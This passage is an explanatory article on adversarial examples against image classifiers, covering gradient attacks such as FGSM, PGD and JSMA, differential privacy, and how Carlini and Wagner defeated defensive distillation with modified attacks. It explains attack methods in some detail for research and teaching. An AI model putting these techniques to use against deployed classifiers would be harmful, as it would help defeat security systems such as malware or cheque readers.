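# Defensive distillation and differential privacy as defences against adversarial examples

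## Adversarial examples, attacks and differential privacy: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a neural network might label a photograph of a car "cat" after changes too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have since proposed many defences. Defensive distillation, from 2015, retrains a network on its own softened outputs. The evidence for it was experimental, as the attacks known at the time mostly stopped working. PixelDP, from 2018, uses the mathematics of differential privacy, a theory for protecting people's records in databases, to prove that no change below a stated size can alter a given prediction.

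### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, passes it through layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for K classes with logits z₁ to z_K

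softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "car", "truck" and "cat" into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. It keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability and is the network's answer. Dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax also keeps the order but flattens the probabilities, and defensive distillation depends on this flattening.

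*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits, F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities and C(x) for the resulting label. An adversarial example is an input x′ close to x for which C(x′) is wrong. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs C(x′) = t, which is harder when there are many classes. For example, a forger who wants a bank's digit reader to read a larger amount on a cheque cares which wrong digit it outputs. A malware author who wants the verdict "benign" faces only two classes, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

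Definitions of adversarial examples differ slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares the network's label for the altered input with the true label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) compares it with the network's label for the unaltered input. The two definitions are equivalent for images that the network labels correctly. If the network mislabels an image, a proof of robustness under the second definition shows only that it will give the altered image the same wrong label.

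### How large is a small change?

Researchers make "slightly" precise by measuring the size of a perturbation with a p-norm. For example, an attacker might change a patch of four grey pixels from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The perturbation is then (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0). The table compares this with a perturbation that adds 0.1 to every pixel.

| Size | What it measures | Change of (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | Change of +0.1 everywhere |
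|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of altered pixels | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second perturbation is larger by the first measure and smaller by the other three. The differences between measures are greater on real images. Adding 0.01 to all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image gives an L2 size of 0.28, the same as changing a single pixel by 0.28, but the L0 sizes are 784 and 1.

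Each measure suits a different kind of tampering. A sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by any amount, so its L0 size is small, while a shift in lighting changes every pixel a little. None of the measures accurately models what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Zhao still defends the convention because specifying a norm and a radius makes the attacker's power explicit, so others can reproduce the test.

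### Gradient attacks

An attacker can find an adversarial example by searching for the smallest perturbation that produces the wanted label. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so attackers approximate a solution, usually with gradients. The gradient of an output gives, for each pixel, how fast the output would rise if that pixel alone became brighter. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the attacks of the time as a loop of two steps. The attacker first estimates how strongly the class output responds to each pixel, then changes the pixels that most help to produce the wanted label. If the label has not yet changed, the attacker repeats both steps on the altered image.

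The fast gradient sign method, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, goes round this loop once. It starts from the loss for the target class t, a number that is large when the network gives t a low probability, and sets

x′ = x − s · sign(gradient of the loss for t at x).

Every pixel moves by the same small step s, up or down according to the sign of its slope, so the perturbation has L-infinity size s. An untargeted version adds the step instead and uses the loss for the correct label. Zhao derives the rule by treating the loss as linear near x. Under this approximation, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most s changes the loss more than this one, which changes it by s times the sum of the absolute slopes.

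That sum explains how invisible changes can have large effects. Suppose the gap between the logits for "car" and "truck" has a slope of size 0.5 at each of 784 pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favours "truck" shifts the gap by about 3.9, which is more than the 2 by which "car" led "truck" in the example above.

The fast gradient sign method is quick but finds worse adversarial examples than slower methods, because its linear approximation is inaccurate far from x. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found better ones by taking many smaller steps, with a limit on the total change to each pixel. Projected gradient descent is the general form of this method. After each step, the attacker brings the perturbation back within the permitted size. Attackers often run it from several random starting points, since a single run can get stuck in a poor local optimum.

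The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, aims at a small L0 size instead. Papernot and other colleagues had published it before the work on distillation. The Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each combination of class and pixel. The attacker uses it to compute, for each pair of pixels, how much changing both would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. The attacker changes the pair with the largest product of these two effects, then recomputes the table and repeats until the label flips or the number of altered pixels passes a cap, beyond which a person would notice.

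### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

Black-box attackers mainly either use repeated queries to estimate which changes to an input help, or train a substitute network, attack it with gradients and use the resulting adversarial examples against the target. These transfer attacks work because an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Keeping a network secret therefore gives it only weak protection, so both Papernot and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker with access to the trained network. Transfer attacks can also get around gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients less useful to attackers but doesn't remove the adversarial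 examples.

These attackers act at test time, after training has finished. Data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate threat.

### Failed attacks and proofs

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label on x. A defence should make r(x) large, but it is usually infeasible to compute exactly. An attacker who finds an adversarial perturbation of size 0.5 shows that r(x) is at most 0.5. A proof that no perturbation of size up to 0.3 changes the label shows that r(x) is at least 0.3.

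A failed attack does not show whether the network is robust at that point, because the search may have missed a perturbation that exists. If an attack of a given size fails on 99 out of 100 test images, the share of those images on which every attack of that size would fail is at most 99%, and it could be zero. This upper bound is of little use if the attack was weak.

The only evidence for an empirical defence is that attacks on it have failed; Lecuyer and colleagues call such defences "best-effort". A certified defence provides a proof of robustness for a particular input and perturbation size, which holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Exact verification of common networks is computationally hard, so certificates rely on conservative approximations. Zhao points out that a loose certificate can therefore fail to prove robustness that exists.

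### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was originally developed to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), an introductory book chapter, gives the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires a man named Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary on its own, but anyone who has both can compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 and learn that he earns $630,000. Exact answers always leak information in this way, because any answer that depends on the data must differ between some two datasets that differ in only one record. The remedy is to add random noise, in an amount calculated from the theory.

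Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the definition in 2006. Call two databases neighbouring if they differ in one record. A randomized computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring databases D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since D and D′ can swap places, the inequality bounds the change in both directions. A small ε forces the two output distributions to be nearly the same. When ε and δ are both 0, the distributions are identical, which gives perfect privacy but makes the statistic useless. The second parameter, δ, is an additive allowance for rare outputs that exceed the e^ε limit. For a database, practitioners usually set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

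For example, a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The count is 41 with Anna's record in the database and 40 without it. The clinic adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 2, which has a symmetric peak and exponential tails. The published figure then exceeds 42 with probability 0.30 if Anna is in the database and 0.18 if she is not. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and no set of outputs gives a larger ratio. The release therefore satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, so a reader who sees "43" learns very little about Anna.

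Depending on the convention, two databases are "neighbouring" if one has a single extra record, or if they are the same size and differ in one record. Lecuyer and colleagues use a more general definition, in which neighbours are inputs at a distance of at most 1 under any chosen measure of distance. This measure can be a p-norm, which later lets them treat the pixels of an image as the records of a database.

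The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. For a database, the unit is one record. A count has sensitivity 1. The average age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100 has sensitivity 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. Moving to a neighbouring database shifts the centre of the noise by at most the sensitivity. At this scale, that shift changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. For the average age at ε = 0.5, the scale is 0.02 years, and *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* puts the resulting error below about 0.06 years with 95% confidence.

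The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead, with standard deviation

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂ / ε,

where Δ₂ is the sensitivity in the L2 norm; this version of the formula holds for ε up to 1. It needs a δ above zero. For the clinic's single count, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it is the worse choice: σ comes to 9.7, against a standard deviation of 2.8 for the Laplace noise. Its advantage appears when the output is a long list. If one person can change each of 10,000 published counts by 1, the L1 sensitivity is 10,000 but the L2 sensitivity is only 100. The Laplace mechanism then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 28,000 on every count, and the Gaussian mechanism about 970. Neural networks handle long lists of numbers, so the difference matters for them too.

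What follows relies mainly on two consequences of the definition. The first is post-processing: anything computed from the output of a differentially private release, without going back to the original data, satisfies the same guarantee with the same ε and δ. The clinic may therefore round its noisy counts and set negative ones to zero without weakening the guarantee. This holds because any event about the processed result is also an event about the original output, and the inequality already covers all such events.

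Group privacy extends the guarantee to databases that differ in k records. Changing one record at a time turns the first database into the second, and each change multiplies the bound by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 for one person and e², or about 7.4, for a group of four. The δ term also grows, faster than in proportion to k. The guarantee therefore weakens at a known rate as k increases, and the same calculation will later give certificates for larger perturbations.

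The guarantee also holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm, as long as the random noise stays hidden. No empirical defence against adversarial examples offers a similar guarantee. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully.

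### From distillation to PixelDP

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. They reported that it cut the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The evidence for the defence came only from failed attacks. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built three stronger attacks, one for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity measures of perturbation size, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

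Several groups then published certified defences, but these depended on internal details of the network, such as the type of activation function, and the groups had tested them only on small networks. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues presented PixelDP as the first certified defence they knew of that could handle a network as large as Google's Inception, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In their introduction, they cite the breaking of distillation as one of the events that led researchers to seek defences with proofs.

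## How defensive distillation works and what it first reported

Defensive distillation adapts a method for compressing neural networks. Averaging the predictions of many networks is often more accurate than using any single network, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a single small network to match the probabilities produced by a large network or a group of networks, which transferred what the larger model had learned to the small one.

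An ordinary training label is a hard label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, so every wrong answer counts as equally wrong. A trained network's probabilities contain more information. For example, a network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. A list of these probabilities is called a soft label.

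The difficulty is that a confident network's probabilities are almost hard already. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. These numbers show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

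softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

Ordinary classification uses T = 1. The table shows the effect of three temperatures on logits that roughly reproduce the example of the 2, leaving out the other seven digits.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 20 | At T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7 | 0.999999 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

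At T = 20, the most probable class is still 2, but the label also shows that the image looks more like a 3 than a 7. As T rises further, the differences fade because every probability approaches 1/K. The small network is trained at the same high temperature as the network that produced the labels, and is then used at T = 1.

On MNIST, a large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for the transfer. After they adjusted a single constant in the small network's score for that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels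 of other digits.

### From compression to defence

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and gave up the compression. Their two networks have the same architecture, because the aim is resistance to adversarial examples and not a smaller network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network F on images with hard labels, with its softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run F on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities.
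3. Train a new network Fᵈ, the distilled network, on the same images at temperature T, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use Fᵈ to classify new images.

Defensive distillation also differs from distillation for compression in two smaller ways. Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature when the large network produces its soft labels, while Papernot and colleagues train the first network at temperature T from the start. Hinton and colleagues also got their best results by giving the correct labels a small weight in training, whereas the defensive procedure trains the distilled network on soft labels alone.

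Defensive distillation adds little overhead. It leaves the architecture unchanged, and the finished network classifies images as quickly as an undefended one. The extra work is a second round of training and some experiments to choose T. Papernot and colleagues had set out requirements for low overhead in advance. They rejected defences that penalise steep slopes directly during training, because these make training perform worse.

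### The arguments for a smoother network

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that if a network were smoother, meaning that its output changed more slowly around each input, an attacker using gradients would have to alter the input more to fool it. They gave three arguments that distillation produces such a network, but presented them as a first step, not a definitive case.

One argument concerns the soft labels. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image with label y is

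−(y₁ log F₁(x) + … + y_K log F_K(x)).

With a hard label, only the term for the correct class remains in the loss, so training pushes that class's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, even for an ambiguous image. Suppose a badly written 7 resembles a 1, and the first network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. A hard label would train the distilled network to assign 7 a probability of 1, whereas the soft label trains it to match the first network's probabilities. Papernot and colleagues expected this to stop the network from fitting individual images too tightly, and so to improve its behaviour on inputs outside the training set.

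The loss on a soft label is smallest when the distilled network's probabilities equal the first network's. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the first network, along with its adversarial examples. Let vᵢ be the first network's logits for an image and zᵢ the distilled network's, with each set shifted to average zero. Hinton and colleagues show that at a high temperature T, the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ is about (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(KT²), where K is the number of classes. This slope is zero when the logits match. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal distilled network would be a copy. They reply that real training uses limited data and approximate optimisation, and that in practice the distilled network resisted attacks better than the first.

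Another argument uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes that also guides the JSMA attack. At temperature T, the slope of the probability Fᵢ with respect to pixel xⱼ is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes l. Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks every entry in the table. They point to the factor 1/T and to the division of the logits by T inside the softmax. For example, suppose that brightening a pixel raises the logit for "car" at a rate of 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "car", "truck" and "cat", the slope of the probability for "car" falls from 0.13 at T = 1 to 0.012 at T = 20.

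This doesn't hold for all logits. If a pixel affects only the logit for 2 in the table above, again at a rate of 1, the slope of that class's probability is about 0.000001 at T = 1 and 0.012 at T = 20. The higher temperature makes the output far more sensitive because at T = 1 the probability is so close to 1 that it barely moves. The logits also change with the training temperature. In the experiments of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), their range grew substantially at higher training temperatures.

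A more serious gap is that the formula describes a network running at temperature T, but the defender runs the distilled network at T = 1, which removes the helpful factor of 1/T. Papernot and colleagues reply that changing the temperature does not change the weights or the order of the classes. They argue that training at high temperature builds the low sensitivity into the weights, so it should remain at T = 1. They call this an intuition that matches their experiments and say it needs further formal analysis.

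The remaining argument relies on a theorem from learning theory. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a training method generalises, meaning that its expected loss on new inputs approaches the best achievable, if it comes close to minimising the average loss on the training data and is stable. A method is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any input only slightly, by an amount that vanishes as the data set grows. Papernot and colleagues argue that distillation minimises the training loss by design. They also argue that it is stable because, at a suitable temperature, two data sets that differ in one example produce almost the same soft labels.

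Papernot and colleagues concede that they have not strictly proved that a distilled network generalizes better than an ordinary one, and that they know of no good theoretical results on whether deep networks can learn in this sense. Even a complete proof would not have established robustness, because the theorem concerns the average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data, and they note that adversarial examples need not come from that source.

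### Attacks on two distilled networks

Because of these gaps in the theory, the case for the defence depended on experiments. Papernot and colleagues built two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10. Each had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image; two pooling layers, which reduce its resolution; two fully connected layers; and a softmax layer. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

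For each data set, Papernot and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attacks per network. They used the JSMA, which alters a few features by a large amount. A feature is a pixel in MNIST and one colour component of a pixel in CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attack set each chosen pixel to its maximum value. An attack counted as a failure if it did not reach its target class after altering 112 features.

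The limit of 112 comes from a study of human perception in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). That paper introduced the JSMA, which succeeded 97.10% of the time on another MNIST network and changed an average of only 32 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. The researchers then showed altered digits to people recruited online. Participants named the correct digit 90% of the time when the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29%), compared with 95.3% for unaltered images and 71% when it had changed more than 112. The CIFAR-10 tests used the same limit, although the study had involved only digits and 112 is less than 4% of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image.

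The two uses of the JSMA also differ in which slopes they compute. The original version used the slopes of the ten values that enter the softmax, because the slopes of the probabilities were so extreme that they led to worse choices of pixels. For the distillation tests, Papernot and colleagues describe an attack that uses the slopes of the network's output. The temperature acts in the softmax, between those ten values and the output.

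The table shows the share of the 900 attacks that succeeded after distillation at different temperatures. Every distilled network ran at T = 1 during the attacks.

| Training temperature | Attack success on CIFAR-10 | Attack success on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
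| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At T = 100, about 4 of the 900 attacks succeeded on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. Small differences between rows mean little, since a separate run on CIFAR-10 at T = 20 gave a success rate of 16.76% instead of 18.23%. The benefit levels off at about T = 20 for MNIST and T = 40 for CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because the output probabilities are by then almost as flat as they can be. The highest of the CIFAR-10 network's ten probabilities, which cannot fall below 0.1, averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40.

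Distillation at T = 1 barely helped on MNIST, and the attack did slightly better on the distilled CIFAR-10 network than on the original. The average of 0.72 suggests that the CIFAR-10 labels were already fairly soft at this temperature, so soft labels alone don't seem to explain the protection. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at high temperatures without distillation and reported strong resistance to untargeted projected gradient descent but none to targeted attacks.

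The defence changed accuracy by less than 1.37 percentage points on either data set. At T = 20, the MNIST network classified 99.05% of test images correctly, slightly fewer than without distillation, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 81.39% correctly, slightly more than without it.

Distillation also made the CIFAR-10 network more confident. Papernot and colleagues scored each test image by the probability the network gave its predicted class, or zero if the prediction was wrong. The average score rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network classified only 81.39% of the images correctly, it must have given the correct class a probability very close to 1 for almost all of those images.

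Distillation also made the slopes much smaller. Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the slopes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation, but for only 172 with distillation at T = 100. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 at T = 100. The researchers reported that the slopes shrank by factors of more than 10³⁰ and took this as evidence that distillation had smoothed the network.

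However, a slope describes only the effect of a very small change at one point, so the output can be flat at an image and still change abruptly a short distance away. Papernot and colleagues had made much the same objection to defences that limit sensitivity to infinitesimal perturbations, saying that they constrain a network only very near its training examples.

They also tried to measure the effect of larger changes. They defined a network's robustness as the average of r(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for x, over the inputs. To estimate it, they counted the features that the JSMA altered to reach the easiest of the nine targets. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the features, or 12 pixels, to 13.79%, or 108 pixels, at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50.

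An average this close to the 112-pixel limit probably reflects where the search stopped, so these figures don't show that the nearest adversarial example had moved that far away. An attack can only give an upper bound on r(x), and this one failed on almost every MNIST target at T = 20.

### Other labels and other attacks

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether simpler soft labels would work as well. They trained the MNIST network with label smoothing, giving 0.9 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others. The JSMA succeeded against this network 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the distilled network. They attributed the difference to the information about relations between classes that distilled labels contain and smoothed labels lack. But they don't mention a high training temperature for the smoothed network, and if it trained at T = 1, the difference in temperature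 could explain the result just as well.

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow had independently found that label smoothing gives partial protection against the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues suggested that label smoothing might be enough to stop such quick, simple attacks, but not more powerful iterative ones like the JSMA.

Their evidence for distillation came only from the JSMA. They acknowledged that the defence might be vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method, to the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, or to genetic algorithms, which search by repeated mutation and selection and need no gradients. They measured perturbations only by the number of altered features and left other measures to future work. The method also applies only to models that output probabilities through a softmax or something similar, because other models have no temperature to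 raise.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* addressed one of these gaps by repeating the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method. The L-infinity size was 0.3, so each pixel could move by almost a third of the range from black to white. They attacked all 10,000 test images on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time without distillation and less than 1.5% of the time at a temperature of 100.

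This test used 100 times as many images as the earlier one and made small changes to many pixels instead of large changes to a few. But the fast gradient sign method and the JSMA both use slopes to choose their changes, and distillation had made those slopes almost vanish. The result was therefore weak evidence about attacks that choose their changes in some other way.

Neither set of experiments included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit such knowledge, since existing attacks were already meant to be close to optimal against any network. They also expected that distillation would not start an arms race between attackers and defenders. In the same month as the follow-up, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with a slightly modified standard attack (*Defensive Distillation is Not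 Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016).

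## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation hardly changed which images were adversarial examples, but it made the network's probabilities insensitive to small changes in the image. The attacks that Papernot and colleagues tried used those probabilities to choose which pixels to change, so they failed. Carlini and Wagner traced this insensitivity to the temperature, which is high during training but 1 when the network is used.

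### Logits that grow with the temperature

When a network trains at temperature T = 100, logits of ordinary size give each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K, so the loss is high. Training lowers the loss by raising the logit of the correct class and lowering the others until the probabilities are again close to 1 and 0. This takes logits about 100 times as large as usual, and multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 is enough to produce them.

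Suppose an ordinary network has logits z and a network trained at temperature T has logits Tz. Since softmax(Tz/T) = softmax(z), the second network at temperature T gives the same probabilities as the first at temperature 1, and has the same training loss.

This undermines the Jacobian argument of Papernot and colleagues, who held the logits fixed. If the logits grow to Tz, their formula for the slopes becomes

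(Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (T · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − T · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) = Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

The factors of T cancel, leaving the slope of the ordinary network. Under this scaling, the trained weights do not make the network less sensitive to its input, so there is no reduction in sensitivity to preserve when the temperature returns to 1.

Real networks come fairly close to it. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, or 83 times as large. The values varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger after distillation at T = 30, in a network that distinguished only two digits.

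### A flat output and an unchanged boundary

When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the logits stay large and the softmax saturates. If an ordinary network has two classes and the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 5, the other class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. If training at T = 100 multiplies the logits by 100, the difference becomes 500 and the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

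The gradient also becomes zero. With two classes, the slope of the other class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits. Distillation makes the slope of the logit difference 100 times larger, but the stored value of p is zero, so the product is zero. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the logit lead of 5, the probability of 0.0067 and a usable gradient.

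Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps their order, so the label doesn't change. The decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal, stays in the same place, so the distance r(x) to the nearest adversarial example is also the same.

The table shows the example as an attacker moves the image towards the boundary, assuming that the ordinary network's lead falls steadily to zero at a perturbation size of 0.5.

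| Perturbation size | Ordinary network: lead | Ordinary network: probability of the other class | Distilled network: lead | Distilled network: probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.0067 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.076 | 250 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.51 | −0.1 | 0.525 | −10 | 0.99995 |

Both networks change their label at 0.5. An attacker can see early on from the ordinary network's probabilities that the change is helping, but the distilled network's stored probabilities don't change until the image is about four-fifths of the way to the boundary. The steady fall is a reasonable assumption because Carlini and Wagner found, on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example.

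Saturation also explains two of the original results. The first is the tiny slopes of the distilled CIFAR-10 network, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign of smoothness. They used 32-bit arithmetic, so the slopes below 10⁻⁴⁰ were at or near the smallest values this format can represent. The second is the distilled network's higher confidence, since larger logits push the top probability towards 1.

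### Why the JSMA failed, and how to repair it

In the original tests on distilled networks, the JSMA ranked pixels by the slopes of the softmax outputs. Distillation makes almost all of these slopes zero, so the ranking becomes unreliable.

The earlier version of the JSMA uses the slopes of the logits, which do not vanish, but Carlini and Wagner say that it fails too. It accepts a change only if the target's logit rises and the combined logits of all the other classes fall, and it gives every class equal weight. For example, a change might raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, from −100 to −85. The attack may reject this change because of the second rise, even though that rise has no practical effect on the prediction, because the class's probability is close to zero either way.

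Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. But scaling cannot fully explain it, because multiplying every logit by 100 would multiply both of the effects that the JSMA compares by 100, and the attack would choose the same pixels. The distilled network's logits presumably also differ from an ordinary network's in some other way.

The repair is short. Carlini and Wagner divide the logits by T, apply the softmax and use the slopes of the result:

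F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T).

They also made two smaller changes, replacing the product of the two effects with a difference and searching single pixels instead of pairs, which made the attack hundreds of times faster. Because the ten probabilities always add up to 1, the new rule amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

To test the attack, they rebuilt the nine-layer MNIST network and distilled it at T = 100. The distilled network classified 99.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.4% without distillation. The modified attack reached its target class 96.4% of the time, up from 0.45% for the JSMA in the original experiments. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. The attack also worked on networks trained at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

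Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison, in which the distilled network looks easier to fool, is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work well on distilled networks. The unmodified JSMA had done better on Papernot and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, so the new version was probably not the best attack on an ordinary network. The 96.4% success rate on the distilled network still shows that it was not hard to attack.

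### An attack built on logit differences

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner followed this short paper with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which they published in 2017. Instead of repairing an existing attack, they treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. For a perturbation δ, Carlini and Wagner minimise

size of δ + c · f(x + δ),

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The function f must be zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label t, and the constant c sets how much weight f has relative to the size of the perturbation. Their choice was

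f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, 0).

This is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest of the other logits. It reaches zero when the target catches up.

They compared seven versions of f on an ordinary MNIST network, with a random target class for each image. The logit difference always succeeded, with a mean L2 perturbation of 3.47. A version based on the cross-entropy loss, which earlier optimisation attacks had used, succeeded every time too, but needed a mean perturbation of 4.35. A version that pushed the target's probability up to 0.5 succeeded only 55% of the time.

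The logit difference works better than the target's probability as the basis for f because one value of c has to work for the whole search. A function based on the probability is nearly flat around the original image and much steeper near the boundary; its measured average slope rose from about one millionth to one half. For the search to make progress at the start, c must be so large that f later far outweighs the size of the perturbation, and the search produces an unnecessarily large change. The logit difference changes at a much steadier rate, so the same c can balance the two terms throughout.

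The logit difference also removes the effect of temperature. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, f becomes 100 times larger, and dividing c by 100 restores the original problem. The attack tries different values of c for each image, so it can compensate without knowing the training temperature. Carlini and Wagner found that the older optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which had failed on distilled networks, worked when it used this f. According to their analysis, dividing the logits by T would also work.

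They built an attack for each of three measures of perturbation size:

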